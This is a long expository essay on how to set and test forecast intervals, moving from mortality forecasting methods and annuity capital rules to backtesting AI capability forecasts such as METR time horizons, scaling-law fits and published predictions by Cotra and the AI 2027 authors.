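When forecasters publish 95% intervals, anyone can later count how many outcomes fell inside them, which is a test that can't be applied to variants without probabilities. Some demographers objected that exact percentages suggest more knowledge than forecasters have. This was a reasonable objection, because forecasters often adjusted the intervals by judgement. In 1999 a time-series model gave Dutch forecasters a 95% interval of 0.6 to 2.8 children per woman in 2050. After studying first, second and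 later births separately, they chose an interval just over half as wide, from 1.1 to 2.3.

### More sources of error

The original Lee-Carter intervals for death rates reflected only future shocks to the model's mortality index. In *Evaluating and extending the Lee-Carter model for mortality forecasting*, Koissi, Shapiro and Högnäs (2006) used a bootstrap to also account for errors in the model's fitted parameters.

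A residual bootstrap reuses the model's actual errors. Suppose the model gives 100 deaths for one age and year, with a standard deviation of 10, and 120 people died. The actual count is two standard deviations above the model's figure. The forecaster shuffles such errors around the table. If this one moves to a cell where the model gives 400 deaths, with a standard deviation of 20, the new table has 440 deaths there. The forecaster then refits the model and continues as in the Poisson bootstrap described earlier.

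The Poisson bootstrap simulates only random variation in deaths, whereas the residual bootstrap also captures errors where the model fits badly. Its intervals can still be too narrow, however. A severe influenza winter raises deaths at all old ages together, but shuffling the residuals scatters those errors across the table of ages and years, where they partly cancel.

Li, Hardy and Tan allowed for differences between people of the same age in the same year. On American and Canadian data, this improved the fit and gave more cautious intervals for death rates. One way to represent such extra variation is to multiply the expected deaths D in each group by a random factor with mean 1 and variance v. The variance of the number of deaths is then

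D + vD²

The second term matters most in large populations. If the random factor has a standard deviation of 2%, v is 0.0004. With 100 expected deaths, the second term raises the standard deviation of the death count from 10 to only 10.2. With 10,000, it raises it from 100 to 224. But this variation is new each year and doesn't accumulate, so it adds little to the width of the interval for a forecast 40 years ahead.

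Shang, Booth and Hyndman (2011), in *Point and interval forecasts of mortality rates and life expectancy*, compared ten forecasting methods using data for men and women in 14 countries. They made 80% intervals for one year ahead and checked them over 30 years. Every method's intervals for death rates were too narrow on average. The Lee-Carter intervals, which allowed for two sources of error, contained only 24% of the outcomes for men and 16% for women.

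The Hyndman-Ullah method smooths the death rates, uses up to six indices instead of one and allows for four sources of error. Its intervals contained about 55% of outcomes for both sexes. When Shang and colleagues fitted it only to data from 1950 onwards, coverage fell to about 35%, presumably because the calmer post-war years gave smaller estimates of the shocks. Fitting only recent data may give a better slope, as other tests have found, but it can also understate how much mortality can vary.

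### Future changes of slope

These repairs still assume that the slope never changes again. Sweeting (2011) dropped that assumption in *A Trend-Change Extension of the Cairns-Blake-Dowd Model*. The Cairns-Blake-Dowd model describes mortality at older ages with two indices, one for its level and one for how steeply it rises with age. In the original model, both indices follow random walks, but Sweeting found that each fluctuates around a trend that changes from time to time.

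Sweeting used statistical tests to date past changes in the mortality trend, then used their frequency and size to simulate future changes, which differ from one simulation to the next. In a 2010 draft, Sweeting wrote that this produced "much greater uncertainty" about future improvement.

Other modellers also looked for breaks, but many used them only to choose the latest slope and extended that slope indefinitely. *Pricing longevity-linked securities in the presence of mortality trend changes* points out that past changes imply a risk of further ones. It cites Liu and Li (2016), who built this risk into a random walk by letting the drift vary.

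Some algebra shows why future changes of slope matter so much in long forecasts. Suppose that the slope changes in any year with probability p, and that the changes average zero with a standard deviation of s. A change with i years left to run moves the final value of the index by i times its size, so it adds ps²i² to the variance. Over h years, this comes to

ps²(1² + 2² + … + h²) ≈ ps²h³/3

As before, yearly shocks with standard deviation c add c²h to the forecast variance at horizon h, and error in a drift estimated from T years adds c²h²/T. The table uses c = 0.04 and T = 20 from the earlier example, and assumes one slope change every 20 years on average (p = 0.05) with s = 0.02.

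| Years ahead | Variance from shocks (thousandths) | From drift error | From future slope changes | Extra width from slope changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 16 | 8 | 7 | 13 |
| 20 | 32 | 32 | 53 | 35 |
| 40 | 64 | 128 | 427 | 80 |

In this example, slope changes add more uncertainty to the forecast than yearly shocks do after about 15 years. A forecaster who tests only five-year forecasts would hardly notice that the model left out slope changes.

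Estimating p and s is difficult because a century of data with five slope changes gives only five observations of their size. If the sizes follow a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated ps² is about three quarters of its value. The largest part of a long forecast's variance, the cubic term, is therefore also the least certain. Omitting the term is still worse than using an uncertain estimate, because omitting it means assuming it is zero.

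### Averaging models and pooling countries

A forecaster can also allow for model uncertainty by weighting and combining forecasts from several models. The variance of the combined forecast is the average of the models' variances plus the variance of their central forecasts.

Combining forecasts from different models widens the interval more when the models disagree more. The forecasts for 2040 by Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues differed by up to 0.8 years for Danish men and 6.1 years for Portuguese women. If a forecaster gives equal weight to the highest and lowest forecasts, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the combined standard deviation is 1.55 years for Danish men and 3.4 years for Portuguese women.

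Averaging can't correct an error that all the models share. In a US Social Security Administration working paper, *The Out-of-Sample Performance of Stochastic Methods in Forecasting Age-Specific Mortality Rates*, Meseguer (2008) tested the Lee-Carter model and one that gives each age group its own time series. In 14 of 16 countries, both models underestimated life expectancy at least 70% of the time.

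Forecasters can also use other countries' histories. The United Nations bases its official projections on a Bayesian model that Adrian Raftery and colleagues published in 2013. As Clark (2026) explains in *Mortality Forecasting as a Flow Field in Tucker Decomposition Space*, the model makes five-year gains in life expectancy depend on the level already reached. Each country has its own curve relating gains to level, but the curve's parameters come from a distribution estimated from all countries. The forecast range for a country with a short record can therefore include slowdowns seen elsewhere. Pooling need not widen every interval, since it can also make the estimate of a country's own slope more certain.

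In *Multi-dimensional Mortality* (2026), Clark tried 231 ways of weighting the average trend of all countries, the trend of countries with similar mortality patterns, and a country's own trend. The best gave 80% of the weight to the average of all countries, 20% to the country's own trend, and none to similar countries. Similar countries didn't help because countries with similar mortality patterns can have different trends. The Czech Republic and Russia were in the same group, but mortality was improving rapidly in the Czech Republic while it stagnated in Russia.

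Pooled forecasts can share an error too. Clark rewrote the United Nations method and tested it on forecasts up to 50 years ahead. On average, it forecast life expectancy 3.3 years too high, while the Lee-Carter model's forecasts were 3.2 years too low. Clark blames the overestimate on the part of the method that derives men's life expectancy from women's, because it missed the narrowing of the gap between the sexes since about 2000.

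### Scaling intervals to past errors

A forecaster can measure how large past errors were and widen the intervals to match, instead of listing every source of error. The wider intervals account for errors that nobody thought to model, provided they occurred during the test period.

*Multi-dimensional Mortality* widens its intervals using the errors in forecasts from six starting years between 1960 and 2010, each up to 15 years ahead. Clark divided each error by the standard deviation the model had given for it. If the model's standard deviations had been right, these ratios would have had a standard deviation of about 1. It was 1.57, so Clark multiplied the width of every interval by that amount.

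| | Coverage before scaling (%) | Coverage after scaling (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 95% interval | 86.9 | 93.7 |
| 80% interval | 75.7 | 87.3 |

The scaling nearly corrected the 95% interval but made the 80% interval too wide. One multiplier can't correct both because the errors do not follow a normal distribution. If normally distributed errors had been 1.57 times as large as the model assumed, the unscaled 95% interval would have contained only 79% of outcomes, and the unscaled 80% interval only 59%. Most errors were only slightly larger than expected, but a few very large ones pushed up the multiplier. The 80% interval needed a multiplier of about 1.2.

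The errors also varied greatly with the starting year. Forecasts made from 1970 and 1980 missed life expectancy by 1.9 years on average, compared with 0.7 years for those made from 2010. A multiplier based on all the forecasts is too large for calm periods and too small for turbulent ones.

Clark's second model, from the *Flow Field* paper, forecasts up to 50 years ahead. Clark tested it on each of 48 countries after fitting it to the other 47. He first subtracts the average past error for each number of years ahead, then assumes that the remaining errors grow with the square root of that number. After he multiplied the interval widths by 1.487, the 95% interval contained 94.9% of outcomes and the 80% interval contained 89.3%. The 80% interval was therefore too wide, as it was in the first model.

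Intervals with good overall coverage can still be the wrong width at particular forecast horizons. Before Clark corrected for bias, the second model's average error was 3.0 years for forecasts one to five years ahead and 5.0 years for those 26 to 50 years ahead. The error grew 1.7-fold, whereas the square-root rule implies that it should more than triple. The intervals may therefore be too narrow for near forecasts and too wide for distant ones.

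Subtracting the average past error can make a forecast worse, because the next error may be in the opposite direction, as it was in the British projections of 2011.

Both coverage figures are also less reassuring than they look. Clark used the same forecasts to set each multiplier and then to measure coverage. The first model's 1,934 test results come from only 164 combinations of country and starting year, and they are not independent, because a forecast that is wrong after ten years is usually still wrong after eleven.

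A forecaster can avoid the problem of the single multiplier by reading each width from past errors. If 80 out of 100 past errors were smaller than 1.2 years and 95 were smaller than 3 years, the 80% interval is the forecast plus or minus 1.2 years, and the 95% interval is the forecast plus or minus 3. This is the idea behind conformal prediction, which *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* (2025) compares with tuning the width on a separate set of years. Conformal intervals assume that future errors will resemble past ones, but they don't require the errors to follow a particular distribution. With time series, their coverage gets worse as the forecast extends further ahead.

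### Wide for life expectancy, narrow for the oldest ages

One result of Meseguer's tests seems to contradict the usual complaint that forecast intervals are too narrow. The forecasts started in every year from 1980 onwards and reached up to 25 years ahead. The table gives the coverage of the Lee-Carter model's 90% intervals in six of the 16 countries.

| Country | Death rates, all ages (%) | Death rates, 65 and over (%) | Life expectancy (%) | Average width for life expectancy (years) |
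|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 66 | 33 | 72 | 3.7 |
| England and Wales | 71 | 32 | 92 | 5.5 |
| France | 100 | 100 | 100 | 10.0 |
| Japan | 36 | 38 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Norway | 67 | 24 | 94 | 3.8 |
| United States | 68 | 76 | 100 | 2.5 |

In 13 of the 16 countries, the intervals for life expectancy contained more than 90% of outcomes, so they were too wide. But in 14 countries, the intervals for death rates at 65 and over contained less than 80%.

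Both can be true because life expectancy combines all ages. In the Lee-Carter model, one index drives every death rate, so a surprise moves them all in the same direction and its effects on life expectancy add up. In fact, death rates can fall faster than forecast at some ages and more slowly at others, and the errors partly cancel. The model also gives old ages a narrow interval because their death rates responded little to the index in the past. When improvement shifts towards old age, death rates at those ages fall outside that interval.

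For example, suppose the model gives a standard deviation of 0.8 years for the part of life expectancy that depends on death rates under 65, and 0.2 years for the part that depends on death rates at older ages. Because one index drives both parts, their standard deviations add up to 1.0 year, and the 90% interval for life expectancy is plus or minus 1.6 years. The interval for the older part is plus or minus 0.3 years. If the younger ages then contribute 0.3 years less than forecast and the older ages 0.8 years more, life expectancy is 0.5 years above the forecast. This is well inside its interval, although the older part is far outside its own.

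Old data also widened some of the intervals. Meseguer used every available year, including those with wars or epidemics. The French data start in 1899 and include both world wars, which helps explain an interval ten years wide. The Austrian and German data start after 1945. The life expectancy intervals were too narrow only for those two countries and Canada.

Shang and colleagues, by contrast, found that Lee-Carter intervals for life expectancy were too narrow. Many of their forecasts missed in the first year because they started from the model's fitted death rates, while Meseguer's started from the actual rates. Shang and colleagues also tested a version that started from the actual rates but used only data since 1950, and its intervals were too narrow as well. Much of the difference probably comes from Meseguer's use of both actual starting rates and long, turbulent histories.

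Because a pension system depends more on old-age survival than on life expectancy at birth, Meseguer also forecast the ratio of survivors aged 65 and over to those aged 20 to 64. In eight countries, the Lee-Carter intervals for this ratio contained less than 60% of outcomes. For forecasts at least 16 years ahead, they contained none in five countries, including Canada and England and Wales. Checking only life expectancy would not have revealed this.

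### Scoring width and misses together

Meseguer's second model had much better coverage. In Norway, its intervals for death rates at 65 and over contained more than 99% of outcomes, compared with 24% for Lee-Carter, but they were ten times as wide. We can't choose between the models on coverage alone, because an interval from zero to infinity always contains the outcome.

In 2007 Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery proposed an interval score that penalises both width and misses. *Forecasting age distribution of deaths across countries* (2025) uses it alongside coverage for this reason. For an interval from l to u with a stated probability of 1 − α, the score is

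score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

The interval score is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it, and lower scores are better. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each year of a miss adds as much to the score as 20 years of width. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% interval of 80 to 84 for life expectancy and another gives 78 to 86. If the outcome is 83, they score 4 and 8. If it is 84.5, the first scores 4 + 20 × 0.5, or 14, and the second still scores 8.

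The score, where lower is better, rewards forecasters for giving the range they believe. Raising the upper limit by a tenth of a year always adds 0.1 to the score, but it also subtracts 2.0 when the outcome lies beyond the new limit. The change therefore lowers the expected score only if that happens more than one time in twenty. The best upper limit is the one the forecaster expects outcomes to exceed 5% of the time, and the same reasoning applies to the lower limit.

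In the Norwegian case, the wider intervals score better only if the average Lee-Carter miss, counting hits as zero, exceeds nearly half the width of a Lee-Carter interval.

The interval score is also useful when models have similar coverage. *Gradient boosted multi-population mortality modelling with high-frequency data* (2025) forecast weekly death rates in 30 countries up to a year ahead. The 95% intervals of its three models contained 90%, 94% and 96% of outcomes. *A penalized distributed lag non-linear Lee-Carter framework for regional weekly mortality forecasting* (2025) reports only minor differences in coverage among six models, and also gives their interval scores. Good results over such short horizons are weak evidence about 20-year forecasts, because slope changes have more time to accumulate.

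Coverage can also mislead a user who cares about a whole path. Chan, Li and Ng (2011), in *Time-Simultaneous Fan Charts*, simulated future death rates for Australian and New Zealand men aged 60. When they drew a 90% interval for each year separately, fewer than half of the simulated paths stayed inside the intervals in every year, because each year gives a path another chance to leave, even briefly. They then built wider bands that contain 90% of the paths in full. For an insurer, though, one year slightly outside the band matters little, because its payments depend on how many people survive over the whole period.

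### Capital for longevity risk

An insurer that sells annuities also needs capital in case its customers live longer than forecast. The European Union's Solvency II rules require enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes over one year. Under the standard formula, set out in a 2015 regulation, the insurer recalculates its finances as if every death rate immediately and permanently fell by 20%. It must hold capital to cover the resulting loss, before any offset against its other risks.

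For a 65-year-old whose yearly risk of death is 1.2% and rises by 10% with each year of age, a permanent 20% fall in death rates adds about 1.8 years to remaining life expectancy. That would cost the fund of 10,000 pensioners described earlier about 360 million dollars. The gain is slightly larger than the 20-month drop in life expectancy between the CMI's 2009 and 2024 models, which took 15 years to emerge.

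One year of unusually few deaths costs an annuity insurer little by itself. The larger risk is that it leads actuaries to revise their forecasts for all later years. A simple random walk makes this risk look small. In the two-age example, the death rate at 80 falls 4% below the forecast in a one-in-200 good year. Refitting the drift with that year included lowers the forecast for 20 years later by about 8%. The 20% stress is much more severe, so it leaves room for errors that the simple model excludes.

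A sudden 20% fall in death rates is still a crude substitute for a change of slope. If death rates fall one percentage point a year faster than forecast, they take 22 years to get 20% below the forecast. The stress is therefore harsh for customers who are already 85, but it may be too mild for 45-year-olds awaiting their pensions, because 40 years of faster improvement would put their death rates about a third below the forecast.

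Insurers can apply to replace the standard formula with their own models. A supervisor who approves a model with a fixed slope may be accepting a much smaller reserve than the formula would require.

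## Testing and widening an AI forecast

Mortality forecasters learned how wide their intervals should be by comparing old forecasts with outcomes. AI forecasters can do the same with a backtest, which fits a model to early data and scores its forecasts on later data, but they have far fewer outcomes to compare.

### Freezing the data

A backtest makes a forecast using only what was known on some past date. In March 2025, for example, a forecaster had METR's first paper, with its doubling time of 212 days (95% confidence interval 171 to 249), and a time horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4.5 came out 273 days after that model. Extending the trend over those days gives a forecast of 144 minutes, with a range of 126 to 178 minutes from the confidence interval for the doubling time. METR measured Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes on the same tasks, about twice the forecast of 144.

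The result is far outside the range of 126 to 178 minutes, but that range allows only for error in the slope. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 started at 109 minutes, so measurement error alone might explain the miss. An interval meant to contain METR's published figures has to allow for measurement error too.

The forecaster then cuts off the data at later dates and records every miss in the same unit. The table adds the three forecasts from METR's January 2026 series. A positive miss means progress was faster than forecast.

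| Data frozen in | Trend fitted to | Forecast for | Forecast (hours) | Measured (hours) | Miss (doublings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 onwards | November 2025 | 2.4 | 4.8 | +1.0 |
| January 2026 | 2019 onwards | November 2026 | 19 | 27 | +0.5 |
| January 2026 | 2023 onwards | November 2026 | 36 | 27 | −0.4 |
| January 2026 | 2024 onwards | November 2026 | 90 | 27 | −1.7 |

Only the first row is a clean test, because METR changed its tasks before the November 2026 measurement.

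Later knowledge can leak into a backtest, for example through revised data. When METR revised its task suite in January, it lowered its estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5. A backtest that starts in mid-2025 but uses the revised figures therefore begins with a steeper trend than anyone could have seen then. Nobody can rebuild the whole series on the new tasks. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

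Release dates can mislead as well. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, but METR did not publish a horizon for it until the following February. METR also warns that it skips some releases, so its list is not a complete record of the most capable models.

The choice of quantity is harder to restrict to what was known when a backtest starts. METR introduced time horizons in March 2025, when it could already see that their logarithm had followed a fairly straight line since 2019. Someone forecasting in 2022 would not have known to pick that measure, so a backtest that starts in 2022 makes the method look better than it should.

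### Many forecasts, few tests

A forecaster could start a one-year forecast every month from January 2022 to November 2025 and collect 47 results, but only four of those forecasts would fit without overlapping. If progress is a random walk with a known drift, two forecasts that start a month apart share 11 of their 12 months of shocks, so their errors have a correlation of about 0.92.

Four results provide little evidence about coverage. The chance that all four 80% intervals contain the outcome is 41% if the true coverage is 80% and 13% if it is only 60%, so this result would be about three times as likely with 80% coverage. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 16 separate years.

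Including more AIs adds little evidence. Nguyen and Fithian had 26 in their data, but several share a base model, and many were never in the lead. A single event can also cause many forecasts to miss. If reasoning models caused the speed-up of 2024, every forecast that started before it and ended after it may have missed for the same reason. A dozen such misses would then be evidence of only one change.

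Shortening the forecasts to three months would give more separate tests, about 19 over the same period, but they would reveal little about future changes of slope.

### Backtests within a training programme

Developers can test loss and benchmark forecasts more often because they can train many small models with one recipe. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested such forecasts in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, using Pythia, a public family of eight models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested copies of each model, saved during training, on 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems.

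Each model tried each problem many times. The pass rate at k attempts is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, averaged over the problems. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted

−log(pass rate) = E + A/C^a

where C is training compute and the constants E, A and a depend on k. Their target was the largest model, trained with about 2 × 10^22 operations. They fitted the curve to models below some compute limit, extrapolated to the target, recorded the error, then raised the limit and repeated the exercise.

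On the school problems, forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts became reliable once the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within a factor of about 30. When the fit used only smaller models, the errors were larger and the fitted constants were unstable.

Even the reliable forecasts for 1 or 100 attempts had an error of about 10% in the negative logarithm of the pass rate. If the true pass rate is 5%, an error of that size gives a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

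When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced compute with separate terms for model size and amount of text, the curve fit the existing models more closely but did not predict the target significantly better. A third version used the probability that a model assigns to a correct reference solution. Its constants hardly changed even when they fitted it only to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, but its predictions were about as accurate as those of the other two. To use it before training a large model, a developer would also have to forecast that probability.

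Every fit in this backtest predicts the same finished model. The test shows how the error shrinks as the fit gets closer to that model, but it can't show how often an interval would contain the results of other large models.

Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026), in *Predict before you train*, ran a stricter test. They trained models to classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in an accelerator. They fitted the Chinchilla formula to 136 small training runs, each using at most 3 × 10^18 operations, and only then trained five larger models, with up to 113 times as much compute. The largest error in the predicted loss was 0.66%, and the average was 0.26%.

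These errors look less impressive given how small an improvement the formula had to predict. From the smallest of the five models to the largest, the measured loss fell by 0.0276, from 0.7859 to 0.7583. The formula predicted a fall of 0.0240, about 13% too small. The fit also barely constrained the loss floor, which could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.2. As with the Chinchilla data, several combinations of constants fit the runs equally well and gave similar forecasts at this distance.

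*Practical Scaling Laws*, the paper whose S-curve did best on five sets of language-model runs, also covers vision, physics and a small language experiment. Bryant and Liu found that their formula had the lowest typical error in 16 of 18 tests on held-out runs. They cite the other two as a reason to publish an uncertainty range with any fitted formula, and they propose using conformal prediction to calculate it. That method still depends on small runs having errors similar to those of large runs.

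To get the ranges in their main results, Bryant and Liu refitted each formula to 200 resampled datasets and measured how much its average error varied. On the Chinchilla data, for example, the Chinchilla formula's typical error was 2.3%, with a range from 1.6 to 2.7%. Because this range describes variation in the average error, a developer can't use it as a prediction interval for the next model's loss.

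### Intervals for untested models

Benchmark scores vary more between model families than one scaling curve allows. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, therefore give each family its own starting level of ability:

ability = family level + slope × (model size and amount of training text)

One study estimates several kinds of ability at once, such as mathematics and following instructions, and converts them into scores with an S-curve for each of 12 benchmarks. From this it calculates prediction intervals for untested models.

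The width of such an interval depends on whether the forecaster already has results from the family. Suppose, with invented numbers, that levels differ between families with a standard deviation of 0.5, that a forecaster knows a tested family's level to within 0.1, and that individual models scatter by 0.2. The standard deviation for a new model is then 0.22 in a tested family and 0.54 in an untested one, so the interval for the untested family is 2.4 times as wide. The statistical guarantees of Cai and colleagues also require many families, and testing a hundred more models from one family would not meet that requirement.

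A forecast of the best AI of 2028 is nearly always about a model family that doesn't exist yet, so the wider interval applies.

### From one recipe to a date

A developer's record of accurate loss forecasts does not show that loss can be forecast as accurately for a calendar date, because the developer knows how much compute the next model will get and an outsider has to guess. An error in that guess can matter more than any error in the curve.

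The earlier curve has a floor of 1.80, an excess loss of 0.50 in the largest run and an exponent of 0.15. On that curve, the loss will be 2.21 if next year's largest run uses four times as much compute, 2.25 if compute only doubles, and 2.18 if it grows sixfold. The last two figures differ by 0.07, nearly five times what the worst percentage error found by Uslu and colleagues would amount to at the same loss.

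The training recipe will probably change too, and the fitted constants with it. In the physics models, the best model size grew with compute to the power of 0.21, compared with about 0.5 for language models. A forecast for a particular date also has to allow for new methods, further training after the text-prediction stage, and changes in the tests, all of which a backtest within one recipe holds fixed.

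### Cotra's two forecasts

Forecasts published in advance avoid leaked knowledge. For example, in January Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026, with a 60% interval from 15 to 40 hours. In March, Cotra called that forecast too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours.

The revision was very large relative to the uncertainty in the January forecast. If Cotra's probabilities were roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings. On that assumption, the chance of a horizon above 100 hours was less than 1%, but two months later Cotra thought it more likely than not.

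One reason was METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but that estimate was too noisy to justify such a change by itself. Its confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 doublings. Suppose a forecaster had expected 7 hours, with a standard deviation of 0.6 doublings. Weighting the two figures by their precision gives about 8 hours.

Cotra had other evidence. Of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once, but only four reliably. AIs had also written a web browser and a compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

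Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours in November, close to Cotra's January median, but METR had changed its tasks by then. METR's November doubling time implies 52 hours. If the task change explains the whole gap, 27 hours on the new tasks is equivalent to 52 on the old ones, which is above the top of Cotra's January interval and about half the March guess.

Measured in doublings, the January interval has an interval score of 1.4 if the outcome is 27 hours and a much worse 3.3 if it is 52. The March guess had no interval, so it has no interval score.

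The new tests also included work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America, AIs did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A forecast of time horizons on checkable software tasks can therefore be right even if AIs still do worse than people at other work.

### AI 2027 and a survey panel

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, made many predictions with numbers and dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026 they raised the figure to about 75%, based on preliminary analysis of further data.

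The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue reached about 20 billion dollars a year, slightly above the predicted 18 billion.

The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 58 to 66% of the predicted pace, while averaging individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider the second method worse, but readers could judge the scenario rather differently depending on which figure they saw.

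Respondents to the AI 2025 forecasting survey, a larger group, made similar errors. They predicted a SWE-bench Verified score of 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also predicted only about half the combined revenue that the leading AI companies earned. Because these errors were in opposite directions, multiplying all the forecasts by one correction factor would have improved one and worsened the other.

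These figures are point forecasts, so they show how far people missed but can't show whether their intervals were wide enough. They also come from a single year, in which the same few companies accounted for most of the results.

### A worked forecast

A forecaster has to base the interval around an AI forecast mostly on assumptions, because there are so few past errors to measure. The example below does this for METR's time horizon, using illustrative inputs that readers can replace.

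The starting point is 27 hours in November 2026. METR's January series gives three doubling times, depending on the years fitted. After one year they lead to very different horizons:

| Doubling time (days) | Doublings in a year | Horizon in November 2027 (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 196.5 | 1.86 | 98 |
| 130.8 | 2.79 | 187 |
| 88.6 | 4.12 | 469 |

METR's newer figure of 3.6 months would give about 270 hours. The table combines a starting value from the new tasks with slopes from the old ones, which is valid only if both sets have the same slope.

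Take 187 hours as the central forecast. Three kinds of error go into the interval:

- **Starting value.** The factor of two in each direction that is common in METR's 95% intervals corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.5 doublings.
- **Present slope.** If the three slopes are equally likely, they differ from the middle one by a typical 0.94 doublings a year. This error grows in proportion to time.
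- **Future changes of slope.** METR's trend seems to have changed once in about seven years, and the fastest and slowest slopes differ by 2.26 doublings a year. Using these as the yearly probability p = 1/7 and the typical size s = 2.26, the cubic formula from mortality forecasting, ps²h³/3, gives a variance of 0.24 after one year and 6.6 after three.

Adding the variances gives these standard deviations:

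| Source of error | After one year (doublings) | After three years (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Present slope | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| Future changes of slope | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| All three | 1.2 | 3.8 |

The 80% interval for November 2027, which extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, runs from 66 to 531 hours. Without an allowance for future changes in slope, it would run from 72 to 482 hours, so the allowance makes little difference over one year. Cotra's January interval, for a forecast of almost the same length, implied a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings, compared with 1.2 here.

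The central forecast for November 2029 is about 8,900 hours, or 4.5 years of human work at 167 hours a month. Over three years, the 80% interval depends heavily on the assumptions about slope changes, as the next table shows.

| Future changes of slope | November 2027 (hours) | November 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 to 482 | 4 months to 57 years of work |
| One in seven years, half as large | 71 to 494 | 3 months to 72 years |
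| One in seven years | 66 to 531 | 2 months to 135 years |
| Two in seven years | 60 to 580 | 1 month to 269 years |

A range from two months to 135 years is of little use for planning, but narrowing it would require better evidence about the slope. The estimate of how often the slope changes rests on a single change, which is also the main reason the three windows disagree.

The formula also treats slowdowns and speed-ups as equally likely. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, which is a reason to doubt this, especially since the January series ends in November 2025 and includes hardly any of that speed-up. If the middle slope immediately doubled for all developers, the horizon would reach about 1,300 hours in November 2027, more than twice the top of the interval. If the slope instead rose by a factor of 1.4, METR's estimate for developers in general, the horizon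 would reach about 400 hours, which is inside the interval.

A faster pace might not last, however. Cotra points out that better methods get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, while the number of human researchers grows about as fast as before. AI's contribution therefore has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra roughly estimates that Anthropic's researchers may already need to work ten times as fast as they would without AI. A forecaster who finds the first argument stronger can raise the top of the interval by more than they lower the bottom, but should say how much of the change is judgement.

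### Publishing and revising a forecast

A reader can interpret an interval only if the forecaster states which errors it includes. The worked example allows for errors in the starting value, the present slope, and future slopes. It leaves out a possible ceiling, biases in the human task times, and another change of tasks.

The forecaster also has to name the measurement that will settle the forecast. This is difficult for time horizons, because METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable on its January suite. Time horizons may also become less meaningful beyond a few weeks of work. Cotra argues that most long software projects are collections of shorter tasks, so an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of any size. She expects this to be only partly true, since dividing up a project well is itself a long task. A forecast of 187 hours needs a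 fallback in case no suite can measure it, such as the share of a named set of tasks that an AI will complete.

Old forecasts should stay where readers can find them. When Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts in November 2026, they linked the earlier ones. Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that AI good enough to replace all of a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029, and all the forecasters now expected it in 2027. They warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

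Keeping a mistaken forecast visible is useful too. The *AI 2027* team published a graph of time horizons that contained an error. Progress at an 80% success rate was 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed, but 1.04 times as fast as a central trajectory from the team's model. If the team had replaced the graph without saying so, readers could not have told whether the forecast was wrong or only the graph of it.

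Revisions to a forecast are easiest to misread when new data and new methods arrive together. METR's change of tasks in January 2026 raised the measured time horizon of Opus 4.5 and shortened the doubling time since the first GPT-4. Extending the trend between those two AIs by a year gives a horizon of 21 hours with the old tasks and 28 with the new, so the change of tasks alone raises the forecast by a third.

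METR makes such changes traceable by keeping the old series available beside the new one, publishing its data and code, and listing each addition and correction by date. Readers can see from that list, for example, that recent horizons dropped in March because METR corrected a modelling mistake.

A forecaster who has new data and a new method can first run the old method on the new data. Any difference from the previous forecast is then due to the data. Running the new method on the same data shows how much the method changes the forecast. Publishing both steps lets readers accept one and reject the other.
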